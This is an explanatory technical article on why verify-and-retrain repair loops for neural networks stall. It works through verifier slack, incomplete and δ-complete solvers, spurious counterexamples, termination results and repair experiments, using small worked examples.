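# Why verify-and-retrain loops for neural networks stall when the verifier is incomplete, times out or reports false violations

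## What is a repair loop, and what can its verifier answer?

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it provably meets a formal property, which is a precise condition on its outputs for every input in some region. For example, a network that replaces a database index takes a key and predicts the position of its record. The property might be that the prediction is never off by more than a hundred positions, even for keys that have not been stored yet. Ordinary training cannot give such a guarantee, because it measures performance on a finite dataset, while the region usually contains infinitely many inputs.

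The usual approach is a loop in which a program called a verifier searches the region for a violation, retraining removes the violations it finds, and the verifier checks the new network. The loop ends when the verifier proves the property. This works as long as the verifier always returns either a proof or a real violation. Real verifiers often return neither, and then the loop can get stuck.

### The repair problem and one round of the loop

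Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write repair as a constrained optimisation problem. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and X for the region of inputs. Then the problem is:

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

The satisfaction function g is at least 0 exactly when the network with parameters θ meets the property at input x. For the database index, g could be the permitted error minus the actual error. An input where g is really below 0 is a counterexample. The other function, J, keeps the network useful. It may be the ordinary training loss or the distance between the new and old parameters. Without J, a constant network would solve many repair problems.

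What makes the problem hard is "for every x". That is an infinite list of constraints, and the loop replaces it with a finite list that grows. One round goes like this:

1. Retrain: minimise J(θ) while requiring g(θ, x) ≥ 0 only at the points stored so far.
2. Verify: search all of X for the input where g is lowest.
3. If that lowest value is at least 0, stop. Otherwise store the input and start the next round.

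In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (2023), Wei, Jia and colleagues give each counterexample a correct label and add it to the training data. Their loop took four hours to produce a verified index for a synthetic database of 145,000 keys. Other loops also store randomly perturbed copies of each counterexample. In practice, retraining runs for a limited number of gradient steps, so the new network may still violate the property at a point already on the list.

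Boetius and colleagues also give an example with a single parameter, θ. The network computes θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and the property requires an output of at least 0, so g(θ, x) = θ − x. The objective J is |θ|. Since g is lowest at x = 1, the property holds only when θ ≥ 1, and the solution is θ = 1. With no counterexamples stored, retraining minimises |θ| and returns θ = 0. The verifier then finds the worst point, x = 1, where g = −1. The loop stores this point and retraining returns θ = 1. The lowest value of g is now exactly 0, so the loop stops.

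The repaired network satisfies the property with no margin. This happens whenever J and the property conflict, because the best θ then lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow.

### Two bounds and three answers

We write m for the true minimum of g over the region. Computing m exactly takes a lot of computation because the verification problem is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, which are units that output max(0, z) for an input z. Tools therefore tighten lower and upper bounds on m.

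A falsifier works from above. It runs the network on concrete inputs, typically starting from many points and following the gradient of g downhill. Each value it sees is a value g really takes, so the lowest one, U, is an upper bound on m. A verifier works from below. It pushes whole sets of possible values through the network and computes a number L that g provably never goes under. Together they give L ≤ m ≤ U, and three cases are possible:

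| Bounds | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| L ≥ 0 | holds | g is at least 0 on the whole region |
| U < 0 | violated | the input that gave U is a counterexample |
| L < 0 ≤ U | unknown | m could have either sign |

The widely used verifier α,β-CROWN has the same three outcomes, named "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run, which starts with a falsifier, then computes lower bounds in one quick pass, and begins a computationally intensive search only if both are inconclusive. If the search reaches its time limit without an answer, the outcome is "unknown".

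Falsifiers are useful in a repair loop because they are fast. When Boetius and colleagues repaired a network that classifies handwritten digits, their falsifier was about ten times as fast as a verifier that stops at its first counterexample, and it could still find larger violations. A sensible loop therefore runs the falsifier until it finds no more violations and only then calls the verifier, which is always needed in the last round because a falsifier cannot establish that L ≥ 0.

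The gap m − L is the verifier slack, and it determines what happens near the end of a repair. When the network already meets the property (m ≥ 0), the verifier can prove this only if the slack is no larger than m. In the one-parameter example, m = 0 at the right answer, so with any positive slack the verifier returns "unknown" instead of "holds".

Many verifiers return an input even when they have not disproved the property, for instance the point where their bound was worst. If the network meets the property at that point, the point is a spurious counterexample. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call this a false alarm and test for it by running the network on the input. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses the more careful term "diagnostic points" for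 everything a failed check returns, and keeps "true counterexample" for points where a computed bound proves the violation. Some repair loops do not make this distinction and can train on spurious points, which is a separate problem.

### Where the slack comes from

The simplest lower bounds use intervals. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, a and b, that both compute max(0, x). Let g = 1/4 + a − b. Since a and b are always equal, g is 1/4 everywhere and the property holds.

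Interval arithmetic tracks a range for each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, and the lowest value of g within those ranges is at a = 0 and b = 1, which gives L = 1/4 + 0 − 1 = −3/4. This bound is correct, since g never drops below −3/4, but it has a slack of 1 because no single input produces a = 0 and b = 1 together. The answer is therefore "unknown". The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), which has a similar pair of neurons, attributes this loss of precision to intervals being non-relational, meaning that they bound each quantity but don't record how the quantities depend on one another. The textbook also stresses that the check is one-sided, so a failed check leaves open whether the property holds.

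Verifiers of the CROWN family do better by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines in its input, which preserves some of the dependence. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any α from 0 to 1. Putting the lower line in for a and the upper line in for b gives

g ≥ 1/4 + αx − (x + 1)/2.

With α = 1/2, the x terms cancel and L = −1/4. Every other α gives a lower L. The slack has halved, but the verifier still returns "unknown".

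### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the standard remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts, bounds each part, and splits again any part whose bound is still below 0. The property holds once every part has a bound of at least 0, and a real counterexample in any part disproves it.

In the example, the verifier can split the region at x = 0. Both neurons are 0 on the left half and equal x on the right half, so straight lines describe them exactly. The straight-line bounds then give L = 1/4 on each half, which completes the proof after one split.

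Intervals need more splitting. The left half needs no further splits, but on a piece of the right half with width w the interval bound is 1/4 − w, so the verifier has to halve the pieces until they are no wider than 1/4, which splits the right half into four. If the constant in g were 1/100 instead of 1/4, it would need 128 pieces. If the constant were 0, the property would still hold, but the bound on every piece would be −w, so the verifier would never stop halving.

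The number of pieces depends on how far the true minimum of g is above 0. Preciado derives a comparable rule for a verifier that checks a grid of points and uses a limit on how fast g can change to cover the space between them. The number of points that suffices along each axis is inversely proportional to the true minimum, and the total is that number raised to the power of the input dimension. Repair tends to push networks towards a true minimum of exactly 0, where the argument gives no finite grid unless the limit on the rate of change is also 0.

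A verifier can also split on neurons, treating "this ReLU's input is positive" and "this ReLU's input is negative" as separate subproblems. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so the splitting must end, and the answer is exact if the verifier solves the final subproblems exactly. However, a method that bounds each neuron by itself may not use the constraint that a split adds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a neuron split may leave the bounds no tighter unless the method can feed the new constraint back into the calculation, which the β part of α,β-CROWN does.

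### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. All the bounds above are sound, apart from rounding errors. A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a real counterexample. It is incomplete if it may fail to prove a property that holds. A single pass of interval or straight-line bounds is incomplete. Exact solvers are complete, and so is branch and bound when its splits eventually remove all the slack.

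In a repair loop, complete and incomplete verifiers differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle every instance only "given enough time", which can be very long because the problem is NP-hard. If it reaches its time limit first, it returns "unknown", just as an incomplete verifier does. Using branch and bound does not guarantee completeness either. The method of Fukuda and colleagues, for example, splits repeatedly and remains incomplete. *E-Globe* (2026) presents a verifier that is formally incomplete but settles nearly all the instances its developers tried.

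Papers in this literature use "sound", "complete" and "verifier" in different senses. Boetius and colleagues apply the first two to counterexample searchers. A searcher is sound if the upper bounds it computes are valid, and complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Under these definitions, a falsifier is "sound but incomplete" even though it can never prove that a property holds, and a "verifier" is complete by definition. A theorem about their loop with a "verifier" therefore doesn't directly apply to a loop that runs a single pass of α,β-CROWN. Two of the same three researchers, Boetius and Leue, use "complete" differently in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), where it means that the verifier terminates. *E-Globe* classifies gradient-based attacks as incomplete verifiers, though most people would call them falsifiers.

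### Properties that compare two runs

Much of the verification literature studies local robustness, the property that all inputs close to a given input get the same classification. A global property covers the whole input domain. Many global properties are also relational, which means that showing a violation requires comparing two runs of the network.

Monotonicity is the standard example. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulators require it of models that score borrowers or price insurance, and of some that support clinical decisions. If an applicant's debts go up, say, and nothing else changes, the computed risk may not go down. To write this as a satisfaction function, take two inputs x and x′ that agree everywhere except that the risk factor is at least as high in x′, and let g be the score at x′ minus the score at x. A counterexample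 is now a pair of inputs. (The formula that Boetius and Leue print for monotonicity lets the other inputs differ between the two runs. Read literally, that is a far stronger demand.)

An ordinary verifier can handle such a property if it treats two copies of the network as one larger network, which is called self-composition. The larger network has up to twice as many inputs to split on. Self-composition can also produce the kind of slack seen in the two-neuron example, where a and b could be the same neuron in two runs on the same input. Fukuda and colleagues instead bound the difference between corresponding neurons directly and split on that difference.

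Wei and colleagues check monotonicity another way. They bound the network's gradient over a region, accept if it has the right sign throughout, and otherwise split the region in two. Once a region is smaller than a set threshold, the procedure returns "reject". A rejected network may violate monotonicity, or its gradient bounds may be too loose at that scale to prove that it doesn't.

### The same loop in control theory

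Much of the evidence about stuck loops comes from control theory, where engineers call the same cycle counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The network they train is usually a certificate, a function whose verified inequalities prove something about a physical system. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, likens to stored energy. It is lowest at the resting state and falls along every path the system takes nearby, so the system must settle there. For a system that moves in steps, g is roughly the function's current value minus its value one step later. A contraction metric does a similar job for pairs of paths. It is a way of measuring distance, varying from place to place, under which neighbouring paths approach each other at a guaranteed rate. Preciado's condition is that a certain matrix,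 built from the metric and the system's equations, has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region, so g is minus the largest eigenvalue. Unlike repair, these loops often start from scratch and have no old behaviour to preserve, so there may be no J pulling the solution back to the edge. The verification step and its three possible answers are the same as in repair.

### Three ways of not finishing

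When a loop ends without a proof, one of three things has happened.

The first is a stall, in which further rounds leave the network unchanged or keep changing it without bringing a proof any closer. In the one-parameter example at θ = 1, a verifier with a slack of 0.1 can prove only that g is at least −0.1, so it returns "unknown" even though the network is correct. Since θ = 1 already satisfies the constraint at every point of [0, 1], retraining gives θ = 1 again whichever point the loop stores next, and the verifier returns "unknown" every time.

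A loop can also keep finding new, real counterexamples forever. Suppose the verifier returns an arbitrary violation instead of the worst one, and each time it picks a point slightly above the current θ but below 1/2. Then θ rises in every round but never passes 1/2. Whether better-chosen counterexamples prevent this is a question for termination theorems, and it arises even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

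The third outcome is an exhausted budget. Preciado's algorithm, for instance, reports failure after a fixed number of retraining rounds. That report alone doesn't show whether the loop had stalled, would have kept finding counterexamples indefinitely, or needed two more rounds. What to try next depends on whether the network still violates the property. If it does, the loop needs more or better training. If the network is already correct and only the proof is missing, then, as Preciado points out, a tighter bound or a finer grid can complete the proof without changing the network.

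## Does the loop end when the verifier makes no mistakes?

The loop may run forever even if the verifier is complete and has unlimited time, so that it always returns a proof or a real counterexample. This is true even if retraining always finds the θ with the lowest J among all those that satisfy the property at the stored points. Boetius and colleagues proved that this idealised loop ends for some simple models and may not end in some other settings. They could not settle whether it ends for a neural network with a bounded region of inputs, which is the case that matters most in practice.

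### What a finished loop has achieved

If the loop stops, it has solved the repair problem. The verifier has proved that the final network θ meets the property on the whole region, so θ is an allowed solution of the full problem. Retraining chose θ because it has the lowest J among all networks that meet the property at the stored points. Any network that meets the property everywhere also meets it at those points, so no such network can have a lower J. If retraining finds only a local minimum, where no nearby network that meets the property at the stored points has a lower J, then by the same argument θ is a local minimum of the full problem.

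If gradient training stops early, the final network still provably meets the property, but it may not be the best network that does.

### Linear models and single neurons

The loop always ends when g is linear in the input x and the region is a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces and finitely many corners. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so the verifier can always return a corner as the worst point. If it returns a corner already on the list, retraining has made g at least 0 there, and g is no lower anywhere else in the region, so the property holds and the loop stops. Every earlier round therefore adds a new corner to the list, which can happen only finitely many times. This can still take a long time, since a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners.

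The theorem covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and deep networks without nonlinear units, for any J. It also shows that these models don't need a loop, because the constraint can be imposed at every corner from the start. Boetius and colleagues did this for database indexes in which a small neural network selects one of several linear models, which then predicts the record's position. Each property of a linear model concerns an interval of keys, so the only corners are the interval's two endpoints.

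With a permitted error of 100 positions, this direct method produced a correct model in 72% of cases. SpecRepair, a loop that penalises violations during retraining, did so in 58%, and the researchers' reimplementation of Ouroboros did so in 30%. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, apart from a small allowance for rounding, so SpecRepair failed in about a fifth of the cases where a repair was possible. The researchers limited SpecRepair to two rounds and Ouroboros to five, which may explain some of the failures.

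A similar proof works for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron when the region is a box. As one input increases while the others stay fixed, the neuron's output only rises or only falls. Each input of a worst point can therefore be moved in turn to an end of its range without increasing g, which gives a corner that is just as bad. The loop ends as before, as long as the verifier returns a corner when several points tie for worst.

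This argument fails even for two ReLU neurons. The sum max(0, x − θ) + max(0, θ − x) equals |x − θ|, which is lowest at x = θ. This point can lie anywhere in the region and moves whenever retraining changes θ, so the loop has no fixed list of points to exhaust.

### An unbounded region

If the inputs can be arbitrarily large, the loop can run forever even with the worst counterexample in every round. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a network for which

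g(θ, x) = max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1,

where x can be any real number and J is max(0, −θ). No θ above −1 works, because a large enough x violates the property. Every θ ≤ −1 works, and the best of these is θ = −1, where J = 1.

The loop never reaches the solution. J is 0 for every positive θ, so retraining without counterexamples may return θ = 1. Then g is −1 at every x ≥ 1, and the verifier can return x = 1. To satisfy the property at that point, θ must be at least 2 or at most −1. Only the first option keeps J at 0, so retraining may return θ = 2. The verifier then returns x = 2, retraining returns θ = 3, and so on, with θ moving further from the solution each round.

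Gradient training would fail here for another reason. The paper notes that g is flat where the worst violations lie, so its gradient gives no direction for removing them. The example therefore applies to retraining methods that can jump to a new θ, such as those that use a constraint solver.

If x could only range from 0 to 10, the same sequence would end at θ = 11, where the property holds.

### A bounded region

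Most properties that people verify have bounded regions, and for these it is still unknown whether the loop must end. Boetius and colleagues point out that neither of their approaches applies. The corner argument fails because the worst point can lie anywhere inside the region, and the other argument fails because counterexamples in a bounded region cannot diverge to infinity.

A bounded region is not enough by itself, however. Let x range from 0 to 2, let

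g(θ, x) = |x − θ| + 1 − θ,

and let J be |θ − 2|, so that retraining stays as close as possible to an original value of 2. The worst input for any θ in this range is x = θ, where g = 1 − θ. The property therefore holds only if θ ≤ 1, and the solution is θ = 1.

At θ = 2 the verifier returns x = 2. The property holds at that point if 3 − 2θ ≥ 0, so retraining returns θ = 3/2. The verifier then returns x = 3/2, and retraining returns θ = 5/4. The next values of θ are 9/8 and 17/16. Each round halves the distance to the solution, θ = 1, so θ never reaches it, even though the verifier always finds the worst violation and retraining is always exact.

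This g is a small ReLU network in which several weights depend on the single parameter θ. The example shows how a run can continue forever on a bounded region, with real violations that shrink towards 0 without disappearing. It does not answer the question Boetius and colleagues ask, which is about repair that can change every weight separately.

This behaviour is well known in optimisation, where a problem with infinitely many constraints is called a semi-infinite program. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) describes the Blankenship and Falk algorithm as the best-known method for solving such problems, and that algorithm is essentially the repair loop. For a convex problem, *Minimal-time nonlinear control via semi-infinite programming* (2023) reports that such a loop stops after finitely many rounds if it may ignore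 violations below some positive tolerance. With a tolerance of 0, the guarantee is only a rate of convergence for runs that never stop.

For neural networks, the question still appears to be open in December 2026. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop is not generally guaranteed to terminate. More recent termination proofs assume that something is finite. Preciado proves that a loop ends if its verifier checks only a fixed, finite grid and retraining always satisfies every stored constraint with a sufficient margin. Each failed check then adds a new grid point to the stored constraints, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of grid points. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves termination for a different repair procedure, assuming a finite time horizon, finitely many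 branches at each step and finite sets of constraints.

Even a sound and complete verifier does not guarantee that the loop ends. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses one to give a loop that trains Lyapunov functions an exact stopping test. The loop can stop as soon as training produces a valid function, but training may never produce one.

This particular loop may not end, but for ReLU networks and linear specifications, an algorithm can in principle always determine whether a suitable repair exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* places this problem in different complexity classes depending on whether the changed weights must come from a finite grid or can be any real numbers, and both classes contain only decidable problems.

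### Any counterexample instead of the worst one

So far the verifier has returned the input where g is lowest. Boetius and colleagues call such a verifier optimal. Most available tools are early-exit verifiers, which stop at the first counterexample they find. These verifiers are still complete and make no mistakes, but with them the loop is no longer guaranteed to end, even for linear models.

The proof uses the one-parameter example from the previous section, where g(θ, x) = θ − x, x lies between 0 and 1, J is |θ|, and the solution is θ = 1. Now suppose that in round N an early-exit verifier returns

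x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

The first three points are 1/6, 1/4 and 3/10. Retraining picks the smallest θ that is at least as large as every stored point. This is always the newest point, so θ takes the same values. The verifier's next point is always slightly larger than θ, so it is a real counterexample. All the points lie below 1/2, so θ approaches 1/2 and never gets near 1. The violation at x = 1 stays above 1/2, but the verifier never returns that point.

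By the theorem, the loop can run forever, but the proof needs a verifier that returns an especially unhelpful violating point every time. A verifier that picked violating points at random would soon pick one above 1/2, but the loop would still not end. If the verifier chose uniformly between θ and 1, the distance from θ to 1 would halve on average in each round, but θ would reach 1 with probability 0. Better counterexamples can therefore stop the loop from settling on the wrong value without making it end. A training margin fixes both versions of the example, as a later section shows.

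### Does the choice matter in program synthesis?

The same loop is common in program synthesis, where a learner proposes a program and a verifier checks it against a specification. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) compared learners given arbitrary counterexamples with learners given minimal ones, meaning the smallest in some fixed order. They proved that both kinds of learner can learn the same classes of programs.

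In this model, a program is a set of natural numbers, and the verifier checks whether the proposed set contains any number that it shouldn't. A learner that receives arbitrary counterexamples can still find the smallest one. It asks the verifier to check each number in its proposal as a one-number set, in increasing order, until a check fails. If a counterexample exists, this takes finitely many queries.

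Limiting the verifier to counterexamples smaller than a correct example the learner has already seen does matter, because it makes some classes learnable and others unlearnable. Suppose the target is "all numbers below i" for an unknown i. Every counterexample is then larger than every correct example, so the verifier can never return one. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, add that if the learner has unlimited memory, the restriction only reduces what can be learned.

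The result on minimal counterexamples seems to conflict with the theorem on early-exit verifiers, since the worst counterexample is minimal when inputs are ordered by g. But a learner can't go through the real numbers between 0 and 1 one by one. Jha and Seshia also let the learner submit any proposal, while the repair loop always submits the network that minimises J. In the one-parameter example, a learner that could try θ = 1 would finish immediately.

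Part of their idea still applies. Using an early-exit verifier to check whether g ≥ −t everywhere, for different values of t, can find a counterexample almost as bad as the worst. This would stop θ from getting stuck below 1/2. But if each counterexample is only guaranteed to be at least half as bad as the worst, θ can still take the values 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on without reaching 1.

Program synthesis also has simple termination guarantees for finite problems. If there are finitely many candidate programs, the loop must end because each counterexample rules out at least the current one. If there are finitely many inputs, the loop eventually runs out of new counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues note that such results don't apply to repair over infinitely many inputs. Computers store only finitely many numbers, but the resulting limit on the number of rounds is too large to be useful, because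 there are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1 and each additional input variable multiplies the count.

### What happened in experiments

In 2023, Boetius and colleagues tested whether the lack of a guarantee for early-exit verifiers caused problems in practice. They modified ERAN, an existing verifier, so that it could either stop at the first counterexample or continue until it found the worst one. It returned one counterexample per round in both modes, and SpecRepair retrained the network.

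The deepest networks came from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and scores five manoeuvres. The property was that "clear of conflict" must never be the least advised option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The researchers repaired all 34 networks that violated it. They also repaired a handwritten digit (MNIST) classifier for 50 groups of 25 images, a small particle-collision prediction network for 100 groups of ten inputs, and 50 first-stage networks of database indexes. The time limit was three hours for ACAS Xu and MNIST and one hour for the others.

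The speed comparisons below come from the Boetius and colleagues conference talk. Runtimes within 30 seconds of each other count as equal.

| Networks | Repaired with optimal verifier | Repaired with early-exit verifier | Optimal needed fewer rounds | Early-exit took less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82.5% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| MNIST | 96% | 100% | 56% | 86% |
| Particle collisions | 90% | 90% | 56% | 10% |
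| Database indexes | 92% | 92% | 0% | 0% |

The optimal verifier usually saved rounds on the two larger kinds of network, but each round took so much longer that it was rarely faster overall. On ACAS Xu, it repaired 28 of the 34 networks and ran out of time on the other six. The early-exit verifier needed fewer rounds in 18% of the ACAS Xu cases, also six networks. So when both loops finished, the optimal verifier never needed more rounds than the early-exit one. Networks repaired with either verifier were about equally accurate.

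Falsifiers also return counterexamples that may not be the worst ones. On MNIST, starting with a gradient-based falsifier and then switching to the early-exit verifier was the fastest method in 70% of cases. The same falsifier generally found no counterexamples for ACAS Xu, so its usefulness depends on the network.

The researchers traced every failed repair to a timeout or to retraining that could not remove the counterexamples. They did not see an unusually high number of rounds with either verifier, which would have suggested an endless loop. The six ACAS Xu timeouts therefore reflect the time needed to find the worst violation and are not evidence that optimal verifiers make loops run forever.

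These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that an endless run is possible. The experiments suggest that such runs are uncommon for these networks and properties, but they tested a slightly different loop from the one in the proof. Retraining required g to be at least 0.0001 at the stored points, whereas the proof requires only that g be at least 0. The early-exit verifier's solver also stopped only at violations above a small threshold. In the proof, the violation returned in round N is 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)), which falls below 0.0001 after about a hundred rounds, so a threshold of that size would eventually rule out the sequence. The researchers left open why the loop ends in practice with early-exit verifiers, and the experiments did not test whether these small margins are part of the reason.

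## How do violations that do not exist stall the loop?

When every reported violation is real, as in the previous section, the loop can still run forever, but each counterexample rules out the network that the verifier just checked. A spurious counterexample does not rule out that network, so retraining can return the same network round after round.

### Why retraining changes nothing

Call θ a candidate if g(θ, x) ≥ 0 at every stored point. Retraining returns the candidate with the lowest J.

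Storing a real counterexample removes the current θ from the candidates, so retraining has to return a different one. If the reported point is spurious, g is already at least 0 there, so the current θ remains a candidate. Storing the point may remove other candidates but can't add any, so the current θ still has the lowest J. Retraining returns it again unless another candidate ties with it.

The one-parameter example, where g(θ, x) = θ − x and J is |θ|, shows this in three rounds. Suppose the verifier has a slack of s, so it certifies the network only if θ − 1 ≥ s. Otherwise, it reports the point where its bound is lowest.

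| Round | θ | Verifier's bound | Reported point | True g there | Candidates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 − s | x = 1 | −1 | θ ≥ 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −s | x = 1 | 0 | θ ≥ 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −s | x = 1 | 0 | θ ≥ 1 |

The first reported violation is real and leads directly to the solution. Every later round repeats the second. The verifier would accept any θ of at least 1 + s, and all these values are candidates, but θ = 1 scores better on J.

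The constraint from the stored point cannot exclude a correct network here, because the property already requires g ≥ 0 at x = 1.

Gradient training stalls for a related reason. Many loops penalise a violation with a hinge loss, max(0, −g), which is zero wherever the network meets the property. The network already meets the property at a spurious point, so that point adds no loss and no gradient. Preciado notes that, in a stall, all parameters θ with zero loss are equally good answers for the learner. Preciado's loop also restarts training from the current parameters and resets the optimiser's running averages each round, so no momentum from earlier rounds can move the network.

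Sampling more points near a false counterexample does not help. The loop in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains until the loss is 0, calls a verifier, and samples several points around each counterexample. Its verifier, Marabou, is complete, so each counterexample is a real violation to correct. If the verifier were incomplete and the network correct, all the sampled points would satisfy the property, so the loss would already be 0 and training would stop before its first step.

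Some losses do have a nonzero gradient at a spurious point. *Hyperlyve* replaces the hinge with a smooth curve that, like an informal training margin, still penalises points where the network barely meets the condition. At g = 0 this curve is half as steep as it is for a large violation, so a false point there would still change the network's weights.

### Solvers that decide only up to δ

In control theory, spurious points often come from δ-complete solvers such as dReal. In a repair loop, the solver checks whether some x in the region satisfies g(θ, x) < 0. It either proves that no such x exists or returns "δ-satisfiable", which means that a slightly relaxed formula, such as g(θ, x) ≤ δ, has a solution.

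At θ = 1 in the example, no x violates the property, but x = 1 satisfies the relaxed formula because g is 0 there. The definition lets the solver return either a proof or x = 1, so it may report x = 1 in every round. It must return a proof only once θ is greater than 1 + δ.

*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (Ravanbakhsh, 2018) describes two ways that spurious states affect a loop searching for polynomial certificates. The unknowns are the polynomial's coefficients, and each stored state rules out some choices of them. First, a spurious state can keep the loop running after it has found a valid certificate. The loop may even move from a valid certificate to an invalid one, because the learner accepts any remaining candidate instead of minimising an objective J. Second, and worse in Ravanbakhsh's view, a spurious state may leave the set of candidates unchanged, in which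 case the loop makes no progress.

According to Ravanbakhsh's thesis, a numerical solver would answer "δ-satisfiable" for every valid control Lyapunov function, even though no violation exists. This kind of certificate must be positive and able to decrease at every state except the resting state. Its value and its rate of decrease both shrink to 0 as the state approaches rest, so close enough to rest they are smaller than any fixed δ. The thesis therefore applies the solver to certificates whose conditions avoid the resting state, and trains with a margin larger than the solver's threshold.

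*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) keeps dReal's spurious points as extra training samples, on the grounds that they do not harm the correctness of the end result. This is right, because the loop accepts a function only after the solver proves the conditions. However, the loop may never reach such a function. The paper makes spurious points rarer by combining a small δ with a stricter definition of a violation.

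### Properties that compare two inputs

Spurious violations are hardest to avoid for relational properties, and monotonicity shows why. A network that computes f(t) = t for t between 0 and 1 is increasing, so for any pair of inputs with x ≤ x′, the satisfaction function f(x′) − f(x) is never negative.

A verifier that bounds the two runs separately proves only that each output lies between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the difference is 0 − 1 = −1.

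Splitting [0, 1] into k equal cells settles most pairs. If x′ lies in a cell to the right of x, the lowest possible f(x′) is at least as high as the highest possible f(x), so the bound is at least 0. But if both inputs lie in the same cell, each output can be anywhere in an interval of width 1/k, so the bound is −1/k. This is negative for every finite k, so splitting never completes the proof. With a thousand cells, a thousand cases remain unproved, each with a bound of −0.001.

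This happens because a pair may contain the same input twice, which makes f(x′) − f(x) exactly 0 for every network. The true minimum of g can therefore never be above 0, so there can be no slack. In the one-parameter example, the verifier would have accepted a larger θ, but here it rejects every choice of parameters, apart from special cases such as a constant network.

The reported pair may also be useless for training. The interval bound of −1/k corresponds to x at the right end of the cell and x′ at the left end, which is not a valid pair because x is larger than x′. If the verifier instead reports the midpoint of the cell for both inputs, g is 0 whatever the weights are. Storing that pair excludes no network, and retraining could never meet a positive training margin on it.

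The proof becomes easy if the verifier bounds both runs together. If x′ = x + d, where d is at least 0, then f(x′) − f(x) = (x + d) − x = d. The two copies of x cancel, so no splitting is necessary. The method of Fukuda and colleagues tracks the difference between corresponding neurons for this reason. In a deep network the joint bound can still be loose, but it can shrink to 0 along with d, so a proof is at least possible.

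Another option is to bound the network's gradient instead, as Wei and colleagues do. The gradient equals 1 everywhere in this example, so a bound with a slack of up to 1 would still prove that f is increasing.

Relational properties that allow some difference between the outputs are easier to prove. Suppose the same network must give outputs within 0.1 of each other whenever two inputs are within 0.05 of each other. The true minimum of g is then 0.05. If each cell has width w, separate intervals overestimate the difference by at most 2w, so 40 cells are enough for a proof.

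### Checking the reported point

The precaution that requires the least computation is to run the network on the reported input before using it. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) describes an early example, NeVer, a tool built around an interval-based solver. The solver returns a range for every input variable, and NeVer runs the network on the midpoints of those ranges. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample is real.

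Testing the midpoint can confirm a violation but can't rule one out. Suppose θ = 0.95 in the one-parameter example, and the verifier reports the range from 0.8 to 1. The midpoint, 0.9, satisfies the property with 0.05 to spare, so the report looks like a false alarm, but x = 1 violates the property by 0.05. A falsifier started from the midpoint would find this violation.

Filtering out false violations also allows a fair comparison between sources of counterexamples. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a loop that keeps only the candidate points that actually violate its conditions. One experiment applied the same filter to candidates from explicitly identified unsafe regions and to candidates from uniform random sampling. The loop needed fewer rounds with the identified regions.

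Filtering out false violations protects the training data, but it does not end a stall. If the network is already correct, the filter discards every report, and a deterministic verifier given the same network will keep producing the same report until something about the verification changes.

The search can ignore points where a reported violation has turned out to be false. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) does this when it uses a neural network to help find failures of a physical system. It simulates each reported failure on the system itself, and if the failure does not occur, it removes that point from the region and searches again. This is reasonable for a search that only needs to find one real failure, but it cannot finish a proof on a continuous region. At θ = 1 in the one-parameter example, the verifier's bound is negative at every x above 1 − s, so infinitely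 many false violations remain after any finite number of removals.

### Refining the approximation

A more effective response is abstraction refinement, which means tightening the verifier's approximation and checking the same network again. This leaves θ unchanged, which is appropriate when the approximation caused the reported violation.

NeVer checks networks that use the sigmoid function, which it encloses in boxes of width p. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 within a box, and smaller boxes enclose it more tightly. After each false violation, NeVer shrinks all the boxes at once by dividing p by 1.1, then repeats the check.

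Pulina and Tacchella tested this on a network that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from its six joint angles. The network had three hidden neurons and learned from 141 simulated examples, all with positions within 0.35 metres of the origin. The property required every prediction to stay within a given range. NeVer proved a range of ±0.6 metres at the first attempt, but needed 11 attempts for ±0.575. At ±0.55, it found a real violation after 12 attempts. Verification took more attempts when the property was close to the boundary between true and false, and repair tends to leave a network near that boundary.

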